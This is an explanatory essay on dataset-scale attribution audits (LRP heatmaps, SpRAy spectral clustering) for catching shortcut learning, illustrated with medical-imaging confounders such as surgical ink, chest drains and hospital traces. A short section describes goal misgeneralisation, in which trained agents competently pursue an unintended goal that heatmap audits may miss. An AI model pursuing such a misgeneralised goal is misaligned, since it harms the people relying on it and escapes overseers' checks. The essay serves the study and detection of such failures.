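# Can Dataset-Scale Attribution Audits Catch Unintended Model Strategies Before Deployment?

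## What an attribution audit is and what it looks for

*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent accuracy, mainly by detecting a photographer's tag in the corner of many horse pictures. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

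An attribution audit looks for unintended strategies in a model before deployment. For each of thousands of inputs, a program works out which parts of the input drove the model's output. The program then groups the results, and a person judges from each group whether the model is doing the task acceptably. Researchers disagree about how much assurance this gives.

### Unintended strategies, confounders and shortcuts

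A model uses an unintended strategy when it gets right answers on the available data in a way that its makers did not want and that may fail on other data. Many of these strategies are shortcuts, which rely on a confounder, a feature that goes along with the label in the data but isn't what the label is about. The photographer's tag is a confounder, and the type of scanner that took a medical image can be another. A confounder in the data does not always lead to a shortcut in the model. Two models can learn from the same tagged pictures, and only one may come to depend on the tag.

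Confounders get into data by two routes, which the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates with a program that sorts photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time near water, so a watery background would correlate with the label even in a perfectly representative sample. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures is an accident of how the data was collected. A model can exploit either the background or the signature. The survey favors reserving "confounder" for its stricter meaning in the study of causes, which is a common cause of two things. Machine-learning researchers often use the word more loosely, for the misleading feature itself.

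Whether a feature is a confounder depends on what the model's makers want. Someone classifying habitats, for example, would want a model that relies on the water and ignores the bird. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) concede in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". An audit ends with a person's judgment because the data do not contain the makers' intentions.

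Shortcuts are also called Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that Wilhelm von Osten exhibited in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered questions in arithmetic, spelling and music by tapping a hoof, and a commission found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested him, and reports in *Clever Hans* that when he showed the horse numbers on cards, 98% of the answers were right if the questioner knew the number and 8% if nobody present did. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. The cue was a tiny upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could produce right or wrong answers at will by making or withholding this movement.

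### Why a test set from the same source cannot expose a shortcut

Hans's ordinary performances would not have revealed that he was reading cues from his questioners. As long as he could see a questioner who knew the answer, he would have kept answering many questions correctly. The usual way of testing a model can miss an unintended strategy for the same reason.

Developers commonly split their data at random, train the model on one part and measure its accuracy on the other. The split guards against overfitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur in new ones. It does not guard against a confounder, which recurs in both parts. Suppose that 95% of the waterbird photographs in a collection show water and 95% of the landbird photographs show land. A rule that uses only the background will score about 95% on both parts, because a random split leaves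 the proportions roughly unchanged. A larger test set would only measure that score more precisely. On photographs in which birds and backgrounds are paired at random, the same rule would score 50%.

In a small demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons in images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but no better than guessing once the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules would have solved the original task: judge by shape, judge by location, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. No one could tell these rules apart from their scores on data from the same source.

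Geirhos and colleagues recommend making tests on systematically different data a standard practice. The common form in medicine is external validation, which tests a model on data from a place, device or period that supplied none of its training data. But different data expose a shortcut only if they break the link between the confounder and the label. For example, a star-and-moon test with random sizes would expose a model that counts pixels but not one that relies on location. Some of Pfungst's predecessors made a similar mistake when they tested the horse Hans with small blinders. He could sometimes see around them, but the testers became convinced that he needed no visual signs.

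### How attribution works

Attribution instead examines what the model used, by giving each part of an input a score for how much that part contributed to one output. For an image, the parts are pixels, and the scores drawn over the image make a heatmap.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is the method behind the horse finding. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the network's output score and pass it back, one layer at a time, until it reaches the pixels. Each unit hands its share of the score, its relevance, down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

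Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution to j from unit i in the layer below. In the simplest case, zᵢⱼ is the value of i times the weight of the connection. The fraction is i's share of the total contribution to j. The outer sum adds up the relevance i receives from all the units it feeds.

Suppose a network's output for "horse" is 8, with 6 coming from hidden unit A and 2 from hidden unit B. Their shares are 6/8 and 2/8, so their relevances are 6 and 2. The two units are fed by three inputs. A has a value of 3, which the connection to the output doubles. The first input supplied 2 of that 3 and the second supplied 1, so A's relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The second and third inputs contributed equally to B, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1 and 1. The second input's total is therefore 3, with 2 from A and 1 from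 B. The final scores for the three inputs are 4, 3 and 1, which add up to the original 8. If the first input were the image patch that holds the tag, half of the score for "horse" would have come from the tag.

The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, which is called the conservation property. Relevance can be negative. If one input adds 3 to a unit and another subtracts 1, the unit's relevance of 2 splits into +3 and −1, which an analyst reads as evidence for and against the class. If the contributions to a unit sum to zero, the rule would divide by zero, so working versions have to adjust it.

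Bach and colleagues point out that many different scorings satisfy conservation, and that some of them are misleading. Suppose two inputs contribute +5 and −3 to an output of 2. A rule that divides the 2 in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions would give the inputs 1.25 and 0.75. These scores add up correctly, but the second input now appears to support an answer that it opposed. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints that several rules can meet, so two careful analysts can produce different heatmaps of the same decision.

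Heatmaps can also come from gradient methods, which score each pixel by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in it. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes a variant that uses the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, which keeps a rough layout of the image, to produce a coarse map of the important regions. Another method, occlusion, covers each patch in turn with a grey square and records how much the prediction changes. All of these methods can mislead. For instance, because occlusion tests patches one at a time, if an image had two tags and either was enough for the model to predict "horse", covering each in turn might change nothing. The review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) concludes that attribution maps are often sensitive to their settings and can hide the shortcuts an analyst is looking for.

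Attribution audits score the features of an input, but "attribution" can also mean scoring the examples in the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two. Training data attribution aims to determine how the output would differ if the model had never seen a given example. Measuring this directly means removing the example and training again, which usually takes too much computation, so analysts estimate the effect with influence functions, a statistical tool that *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reviews. For the Ferrari with the added tag, attribution to the input would highlight the tag, while attribution to training examples would, if it worked well, return tagged horse pictures. Zhang and colleagues also describe scores for components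 inside the network, such as single neurons, and some researchers would base audits on internal features of that kind.

### From single heatmaps to a whole dataset

A heatmap explains one decision. If it highlights a tag, the analyst can test whether the model relies on the tag by removing or adding it. But a heatmap that highlights the horse is evidence about that picture only. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) states that heatmaps of individual predictions do not permit the conclusion that a model "consistently avoids Clever Hans behavior".

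This is worse for rare strategies, because a small random sample will probably miss them. Suppose a model uses a shortcut on one image in 200. An analyst who draws 20 heatmaps at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. Inspecting every heatmap is impractical too. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe expert inspection of individual heatmaps as laborious, costly and hard to scale. They developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which computes a heatmap for every image of interest and groups similar ones using a standard clustering technique. A person then judges a handful of groups. An odd heatmap is much harder to dismiss as a fluke when it is grouped with forty similar ones.

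Grouping also means that nobody has to guess the confounder beforehand. A tester who designs a new test set must decide what to vary, whereas an auditor can wait to see which patterns appear. But those patterns must be visible. SpRAy finds strategies that leave frequently recurring patterns in the heatmaps, and some confounders leave none that a person would recognise. Geirhos and colleagues mention high-frequency patterns, almost invisible to the eye, that networks use to classify objects. A heatmap of such a decision might highlight the object and look normal. An unintended strategy that the model uses but the audit does not show is a miss. The rate of misses matters more than the number of finds, because a developer who sees a clean audit may release the model.

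### Misgeneralised goals

The models discussed so far give one answer to one input, but systems that act over many steps can fail in ways that are harder to trace to any part of an image. One such failure is a misgeneralised goal, which matches the intended goal throughout training but differs from it in new situations, while the system stays competent. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in agents that learn from rewards. One agent was trained on game levels where a coin was always at the far end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the end of the level.

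This closely resembles a shortcut, as Langosco and colleagues also note, because in both cases the system learned something that went along with success in training instead of what its makers cared about. But the horse classifier loses much of its ability to recognise horses when the tag disappears, while the game agent can still run and dodge in the new setting and uses that ability for the wrong purpose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem as one in which the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally. The paper also distinguishes the problem from specification gaming, in which the reward itself was badly chosen, since a misgeneralised goal can arise even when every reward in training was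 correct.

An agent that stays competent while pursuing the wrong goal can steer towards very bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one may do little harm beyond accidents. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that improving such a system's model of its surroundings can make this worse, because the system will then plan more skilfully towards the wrong goal. Such a goal is hard to detect from heatmaps, because each heatmap covers a single decision, while a goal becomes apparent from where a long series of decisions leads.

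### Three views and four questions

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that clustering heatmaps across a whole dataset, and having a person judge the clusters, reveals unintended strategies that accuracy scores and manual inspection miss. A rival view, close to what Geirhos and colleagues recommend, is that developers should focus on testing with different data, where a harmful shortcut lowers accuracy whether or not anyone can interpret a heatmap. A third view is that input heatmaps are too shallow, and that an audit should examine the concepts a model has formed internally and compare the model with others.

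These views differ on four questions. Can clustering find a strategy that nobody has named? Would an audit have caught the failures of medical imaging models in time? Does a method developed on images carry over to large language models, whose inputs and outputs are text? Can any such audit reveal a misgeneralised goal while the system still behaves exactly as intended?

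## Hidden confounders in medical imaging and how they came to light

Between 2018 and 2022, researchers showed that image classifiers for pneumonia, hip fracture, collapsed lung, COVID-19 and melanoma could depend heavily on features that are not signs of the disease. Most were research models, but one was a product approved for the European market.

Nearly all the studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a random image with the disease a higher score than a random image without it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a model that always ranks the pair correctly gets 1.

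### Surgical ink and chest drains

Before removing a suspicious mole, a doctor may mark the skin around it with violet ink. Winkler and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the ink changes the output of a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) without and with ink. For a third set, they cropped the ink out of the pictures.

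The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the 107 benign moles on unmarked skin, 58 when the same moles had ink around them, and 3 when the ink was cropped out. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 in the other two sets. Since the lesions were the same throughout, the ink is the only plausible cause of the 41 extra false alarms, and heatmaps also implicated it. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas among the classifier's training images, which numbered at least 120,000.

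The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.969 to 0.922, because ink raised scores in general and most melanomas still ranked above most moles. But many moles now scored above the alarm threshold. The cropped pictures also gave fewer false alarms than the unmarked ones, perhaps because something else in the surrounding skin had been causing false alarms, or because cropping made the mole larger.

Chest drains led another model to miss patients in danger. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a reproduction of CheXNet, a published classifier other researchers had trained on 112,120 chest X-rays from the US National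 Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain.

The dataset had no label for drains, so a radiologist reviewed the test images and labelled those that showed one. The model's overall AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched the published figure. It was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. About 80% of the pneumothoraces in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated. Doctors would want the software to find the untreated cases, which can be fatal.

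Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then checked whether a program could have helped. They applied k-means, a simple clustering method, to the network's internal features for the pneumothorax images, and compared a cluster with many model errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the first cluster and 84% in the second. On a dataset of limb X-rays, the same method failed to separate images with metal implants from those without, even though the model's accuracy differed between the two. In both trials, the researchers already knew which feature to look for.

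### Traces of the hospital

Ink and drains are visible, so a person can remove or label them, but signs of which hospital took an image are harder to remove. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

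A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. After outside reviewers had read the analysis, Zech and colleagues added a comparison in which they scored each X-ray only by its hospital's pneumonia rate. This reached an AUC of 0.861.

That figure follows from the share of images that came from each hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. In a random pair with one image of each kind, there is a 73% chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. There is a 25% chance that both are from the same hospital, a tie that counts as half. Adding 0.73 and half of 0.25 gives about 0.86.

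Within a single hospital, where identifying the hospital doesn't help predict pneumonia, the network's AUC was much lower, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. The 0.815 in Indiana is no worse than either. The 0.931 overstated how well the network read X-rays, because the network also benefited from telling a hospital with many pneumonia cases from one with few. The fall in Indiana probably came from losing that advantage rather than from reading the X-rays there badly. The Indiana figure is also imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

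To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the model's AUC was 0.739 in an ordinary test on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which strongly linked hospital to disease, the AUC rose to 0.899 in the ordinary test but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

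A network can use the hospital as a shortcut only if it can recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and this proved very easy. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to name the source of an X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from the NIH and Mount Sinai. Heatmaps showed that it used the small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have removed the shortcut, because when the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 regions each, an average of about 36 regions were each enough on their own to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty.

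Models built for a single hospital face the same problem on a smaller scale. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards, where pneumonia was more common, from those taken in the emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The researchers found out why it could do this only when they looked through the images themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were visibly inverted, with air in white instead of black.

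In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) went on to measure how much a diagnosis can depend on such traces. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai's hospitals, with five facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about the hospital's handling of the case, such as the scanner, the technician and the priority of the order. Models predicted all 19 variables from the image better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the type of scanner and 0.79 for whether the order was a priority, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

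Badgeley and colleagues then altered the test set instead of the images. They kept all 207 test images with a fracture and varied how they chose the fracture-free images. When they chose these at random, the AUC was 0.77. Matching patients on age and sex barely changed it (0.76). Also matching on weight, pain and recent falls lowered it to 0.67, and adding the hospital variables lowered it to 0.52, which is no better than guessing. An analyst who had balanced the test set only for age and sex would have approved the model.

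The result from Badgeley and colleagues does not show that networks in general cannot detect hip fractures. To train many models quickly, they took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its description of each X-ray to ten numbers and fitted a simple classifier to those. Scanner type was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the classifier had plenty of information about the scanner and perhaps little about the bone. Its training set also contained only 572 images with fractures.

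The researchers repeated the matching test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Adelaide, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model crops the X-ray to the hip joint and then examines the joint at high resolution, which may have kept it from using features elsewhere in the image. However, the Adelaide dataset had fewer variables to match on, so the test could not rule out that the model relied on an unrecorded one.

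### COVID-19 models built from mismatched collections

The same problem appeared in an extreme form during the pandemic. Many research groups published models that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. Their training data often combined one collection in which every patient had COVID-19 with another in which none did, so any consistent difference between the two collections predicted the disease perfectly. Some groups took their comparison X-rays from children aged one to five, while the COVID-19 patients were over 40 on average, so a network could have sorted the images by rib cage size.

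DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt COVID-19 detection models to test them. They used 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 from an online repository, whose curators had taken many of them from figures in scientific articles. The X-rays of other patients came from the NIH collection. The models did well on new images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

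The loss was just as large with simpler models, so the networks' complexity probably did not cause it. It was also just as large when DeGrave and colleagues tested the original models counting as positive only those Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. X-rays in journal articles tend to show the disease clearly, so a difference in how the two collections defined COVID-19 might otherwise have explained the loss.

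Heatmaps then helped identify what the models were using. They sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also left-right markers, arrows that journal authors had drawn on the images, the edges of the picture and the outline of the heart. As a further check, DeGrave and colleagues trained generative networks to redraw negative X-rays to pass for positive ones, and vice versa. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also added and removed markers and altered the borders of the image.

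Neither technique proves that a marker changes a diagnosis, so the researchers edited some images by hand. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the COVID-19 collection, also raised the model's estimate.

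Part of the half of the performance that remained in Spain also came from shortcuts. The same difference in patient positioning existed in the Spanish data, so a model that relied on it would have kept some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, equally well in both datasets. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a model that uses it as a shortcut can still perform well on the outside data. They conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

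In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) tried to remove confounders by cleaning the data. They avoided images from journal articles, used raw files where they could get them and cropped every image to the area around the lungs, which removed most markers and arrows. A model trained on images of COVID-19 patients from Germany and pneumonia patients from the NIH still got an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from elsewhere. An AUC below 0.5 means the model ranked more pairs of COVID-19 and pneumonia images wrongly than correctly, which could happen if a cue for COVID-19 in the first collections was a cue for ordinary pneumonia in the others.

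Training on two collections from the same hospital region in Spain narrowed the gap, but the AUC was still 0.96 on familiar sources and 0.63 on new ones. Further training on 160 images from two of the new sources improved the results on those sources. Ben Ahmed and colleagues then examined Grad-CAM heatmaps but could not tell whether the model had begun to use signs of disease.

### Race, which experts cannot see in the images

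Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, found that standard neural networks can be trained to predict a patient's self-reported race from an X-ray, which radiologists generally believe they cannot do themselves. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 for chest X-rays from hospitals that had supplied none of the training data, between 0.87 and 0.96 for chest CT scans, and 0.81 for mammograms.

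The researchers found no simple explanation for the networks' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached 0.61 at best. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which carry information about bone density, made little difference. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment did about as well, so differences between hospitals or scanners did not explain the result either.

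No single part of the image was responsible. Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares, and removing any one of them hardly affected the predictions. In most cases, a single square was nearly as good as the whole image. When they covered the regions that heatmaps had marked as important, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The networks could still predict race after the images were filtered until only fine texture remained. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that the radiologists on the team could not be sure these filtered images were X-rays.

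The researchers had trained these networks to predict race. An experiment in the earlier version comes closer to clinical use. Banerjee and colleagues trained a network only to detect disease, froze it, and then fitted a new final layer to predict race from its internal features. The AUC for Black patients was 0.86. The network therefore contained information about race without having been trained to predict it, but the experiment does not show that it used this information in its diagnoses. Race is a potential confounder here, and no one has yet traced a wrong diagnosis in these experiments to it.

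The finding may also be narrower than "medical images reveal race". *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar attempt with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex well at a second institution, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalize. The researchers concluded that the networks had inferred race from other characteristics that differ between racial groups in large populations. Chest X-rays may hold a signal that heart ultrasounds lack, or the signal in X-rays may be a mixture of many small differences that Gichoya and colleagues failed to separate.

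### Where the confounders were and what exposed them

| Case | Confounder | Location in the image | What exposed it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, Winkler and colleagues | Surgical ink | Local | Same lesions with and without ink, supported by heatmaps | Product on the European market |
| Collapsed lung, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drain | Local | A radiologist's review of errors, then relabelling | Reproduction of a published research model |
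| Pneumonia, Zech and colleagues | Hospital and department | Local token and diffuse traces, throughout a site's images | Outside data, then controlled disease rates | Researchers' own models, before publication |
| Hip fracture, Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner, other hospital variables and patient traits | Mostly diffuse | Matched comparison | Researchers' own model, before publication |
| COVID-19, DeGrave and colleagues | Markers, arrows, positioning | Local and site-wide | Outside data, then heatmaps, redrawn images and edits | Rebuilt versions of published research models |
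| COVID-19, Ben Ahmed and colleagues | Source of the image, exact cue unknown | Probably diffuse | Outside data; heatmaps inconclusive | Researchers' own models, after others had published similar ones |
| Race, Gichoya and colleagues | Race, as a potential confounder | Diffuse | Networks trained to predict it | Research models; no evidence of use in a diagnosis |

Ink, drains and drawn arrows each occupy a small part of the image and appear in only some images. They are the easiest confounders to confirm because a researcher can compare images with and without the object inside one hospital. Testing at a second hospital may not expose them, since some, like drains, are standard treatment everywhere. Zech and colleagues warn that a model which relies on common medical practice may do well at new hospitals but still be of little use to an emergency doctor whose patients don't have a drain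 yet.

Some features run through all of a site's images, such as the style of a left-right marker, the scanner's processing or the hospital's file compression. They are hard to notice from within the hospital because nobody there has an image without them for comparison. They came to light when researchers brought in images from elsewhere or when two departments used different equipment. A local feature, such as the metal token used as a left-right marker, would show up on a heatmap as a bright spot in the corner, but others are spread too widely for a heatmap to mark a particular spot. Race is the most diffuse case, and models can still predict it when all the images come from the same hospital and equipment, where scanner traces would no longer distinguish patients.

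None of the seven teams first suspected a confounder because of a heatmap. Winkler and colleagues chose to study ink before they looked at any heatmaps. DeGrave and colleagues designed their test on outside data before turning to heatmaps, which then led them to the markers and shoulders they later edited. No team grouped heatmaps across a whole dataset, so these cases do not show whether an audit would have found the confounders sooner.

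Most of the discoveries came before any patient could have been harmed. Zech, Badgeley and their colleagues found the flaws in models they had built for their own research. Other groups had already published the COVID-19 models as accurate, but a news report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where DeGrave and his co-authors worked, describes them as "potential tools" and discusses errors that could follow if hospitals adopted them. Only the melanoma classifier was already on the market when Winkler and colleagues published the effect of the ink.

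### Marketed devices and recalls

None of these confounders came to light through a recall or a complaint from a clinic, but shortcuts could still be common in marketed devices. A recall starts when someone notices a failure, and the errors a shortcut produces look ordinary one at a time. A dermatologist who sees the software flag a benign mole marked with ink has no reason to blame the ink, because it also flags some moles without ink. The pattern appears only when someone sorts many errors by whether ink was present. Few recalls for this cause could therefore mean that few devices have the problem or that nobody has sorted the errors.

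Banerjee and colleagues write that if a model used race to misclassify every Black patient, radiologists working from the same images would be unable to tell. They also found in 2021 that the public regulatory documents for products cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not report results for the relevant clinical and demographic groups, so an outsider could not have checked for such a pattern from those documents.

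The information regulators publish tends to concern overall accuracy. Badgeley and colleagues cite an FDA letter about OsteoDetect, software that helps doctors find fractures. The letter gives the doctors' AUC as 0.84 without the software and 0.89 with it. These figures are evidence that the product helps, but they do not show which features the software relies on. Badgeley and colleagues infer from the letter's description that the developers trained the software on images in which people had marked the location of the fracture, a method that may make shortcuts less likely.

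Testing after approval has the same limit. *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions* (Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues, 2025) examined how an approved network performed in Australian primary care clinics on lesions that might be melanoma. Buyers can use field studies like this to learn whether a device works in a given setting. But if the accuracy is lower than the manufacturer's figure, the cause could be a shortcut, a different mix of patients, a different camera or less practised users, and buyers cannot tell which from the accuracy alone. Winkler and colleagues could identify the cause only because they photographed each lesion both ways.

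To find a cause from routine records, an investigator would need each patient's image, model output and confirmed diagnosis, along with the scanner, the department and anything else that might have left a trace in the image. The investigator could then repeat the matching test that exposed the hip fracture model. Badgeley and colleagues point out that even the largest public X-ray collections lack details of the equipment and the hospital's procedures.

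## The case for clustering heatmaps across a dataset

None of the teams in the medical cases grouped heatmaps across a whole dataset. Sebastian Lapuschkin, Wojciech Samek, Klaus-Robert Müller, Christopher Anders and their colleagues argue that a developer can find a shortcut nobody suspects by grouping them this way.

A model that relies on a shortcut uses it repeatedly, so its heatmaps should fall into a few recurring patterns, such as a bright corner in every tagged picture of a horse. A person would then only have to judge those patterns. Lapuschkin and colleagues add that people who lack the subject knowledge to interpret heatmaps may still notice that a model is behaving erratically.

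The audit clusters heatmaps instead of images because a tag covers only a few pixels. Clustering the horse photographs directly produced groups that reflected the colours and layout of the scenes. Comparing scores would not have exposed the reliance on the tag either. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures of a class above other pictures. For horses, it was 80.5% for the classifier that relied on the tag and 81.6% for a neural network that ignored it. The two models' scores differed widely for birds, dogs and sheep, but were much closer for horses, boats and aeroplanes, where at least one of the models had learned a shortcut.

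### How SpRAy works

SpRAy audits one class at a time, such as all the test images labelled "horse". It first computes a heatmap for every image. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP, but *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review from the same group, notes that other methods, such as occlusion, can replace it. If the chosen method fails to highlight a cue, that cue cannot form a cluster.

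The program then shrinks every heatmap to the same small grid, which speeds up the calculation and makes the result more robust. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance in each cell of a 20 by 20 grid and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50. Because the program compares heatmaps cell by cell, it works best when a feature appears in the same place each time. *Identifying Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Strategies of Convolutional Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes an audit of brain scans in which the researchers first warped every heatmap to fit a standard brain.

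Next, the program links each heatmap to its k nearest neighbours, the heatmaps most like it. Lapuschkin and colleagues set k to the logarithm of the number of images, which is about 7 for 1,000 images. A link counts in both directions, even if only one heatmap has the other among its nearest neighbours.

For example, six pictures of horses might have heatmaps with only two cells each, one for the centre of the picture and one for the corner. In three pictures the model relied on the horse in the centre, and in the other three it relied on a tag in the corner.

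| Heatmap | Centre | Corner | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | B, C |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | A, C |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | A, B |
| D | 0.1 | 0.9 | E, F |
| E | 0.2 | 0.9 | D, F |
| F | 0.1 | 0.8 | D, E |

With k set to 2, the links form two separate triangles, ABC and DEF. A person can see this at once, but a program needs a way to count the groups among hundreds of heatmaps with 400 cells each. It uses the graph Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column for each heatmap:

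L = D − W

W has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 everywhere else. D has each heatmap's number of links on its diagonal. Lapuschkin and colleagues use a normalised version of L, which adjusts for the number of links and lets them compare classes of different sizes. In the example every heatmap has two links, so normalising halves every entry. The row for A then contains 1 for A, −0.5 for B and C, and 0 for the others.

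The program then computes the eigenvalues of this matrix. Multiplying the matrix by certain lists of numbers, with one number per heatmap, scales every number in the list by the same factor, and that factor is an eigenvalue. For example, if A, B and C each get 1 and the others get 0, the row for A gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Every other row also gives 0, so 0 is an eigenvalue. Giving 1 to D, E and F instead produces a second zero eigenvalue. Each separate group contributes exactly one, so the number of zero eigenvalues is the number of groups.

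Now give A the number 1, B the number −1 and the rest 0. The row for A gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the row for B gives −1.5 and the others give 0, so the factor is 1.5. Each triangle has two independent lists with this factor. In ascending order, the six eigenvalues are therefore:

0, 0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5

The jump after the second value is the eigengap, and it shows that there are two clusters.

Real heatmaps rarely fall into completely separate groups. If one extra link joined C to D, the eigenvalues would be about 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. Only one is exactly zero now, but the largest gap still comes after the second. With enough overlap, the clear gap disappears. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated this with random numbers drawn from four bell curves, centred on 2, 4, 6 and 8. When the curves had a standard deviation of 0.2, the first four eigenvalues were exactly zero. At 0.4 they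 were no longer all zero, but a clear gap still followed the fourth. At 0.8 there was no clear gap. Ulrike von Luxburg's *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007), whose recommended settings Lapuschkin's team follows, also warns that the eigengap is ambiguous when clusters are noisy or overlap.

A strategy can also be too rare to form a separate group. Every heatmap links to k others, so a group of k or fewer heatmaps always has links to heatmaps outside it. If only two of the six heatmaps had bright corners, each would have to link to a heatmap with a bright centre.

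Once the program has an estimate of the number of clusters, it uses a standard technique such as k-means to assign each heatmap to one of them. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* points out that Lapuschkin and colleagues do not explain why they chose spectral clustering over other techniques.

### What the person does

The group has published tools for the last step, inspection. *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2021) presents three programs: Zennit computes heatmaps, CoRelAy clusters them, and ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. ViRelAy draws a map in which each point is an image and images with similar heatmaps lie close together. A common way to make such a map is t-SNE, which reduces data with many dimensions to two.

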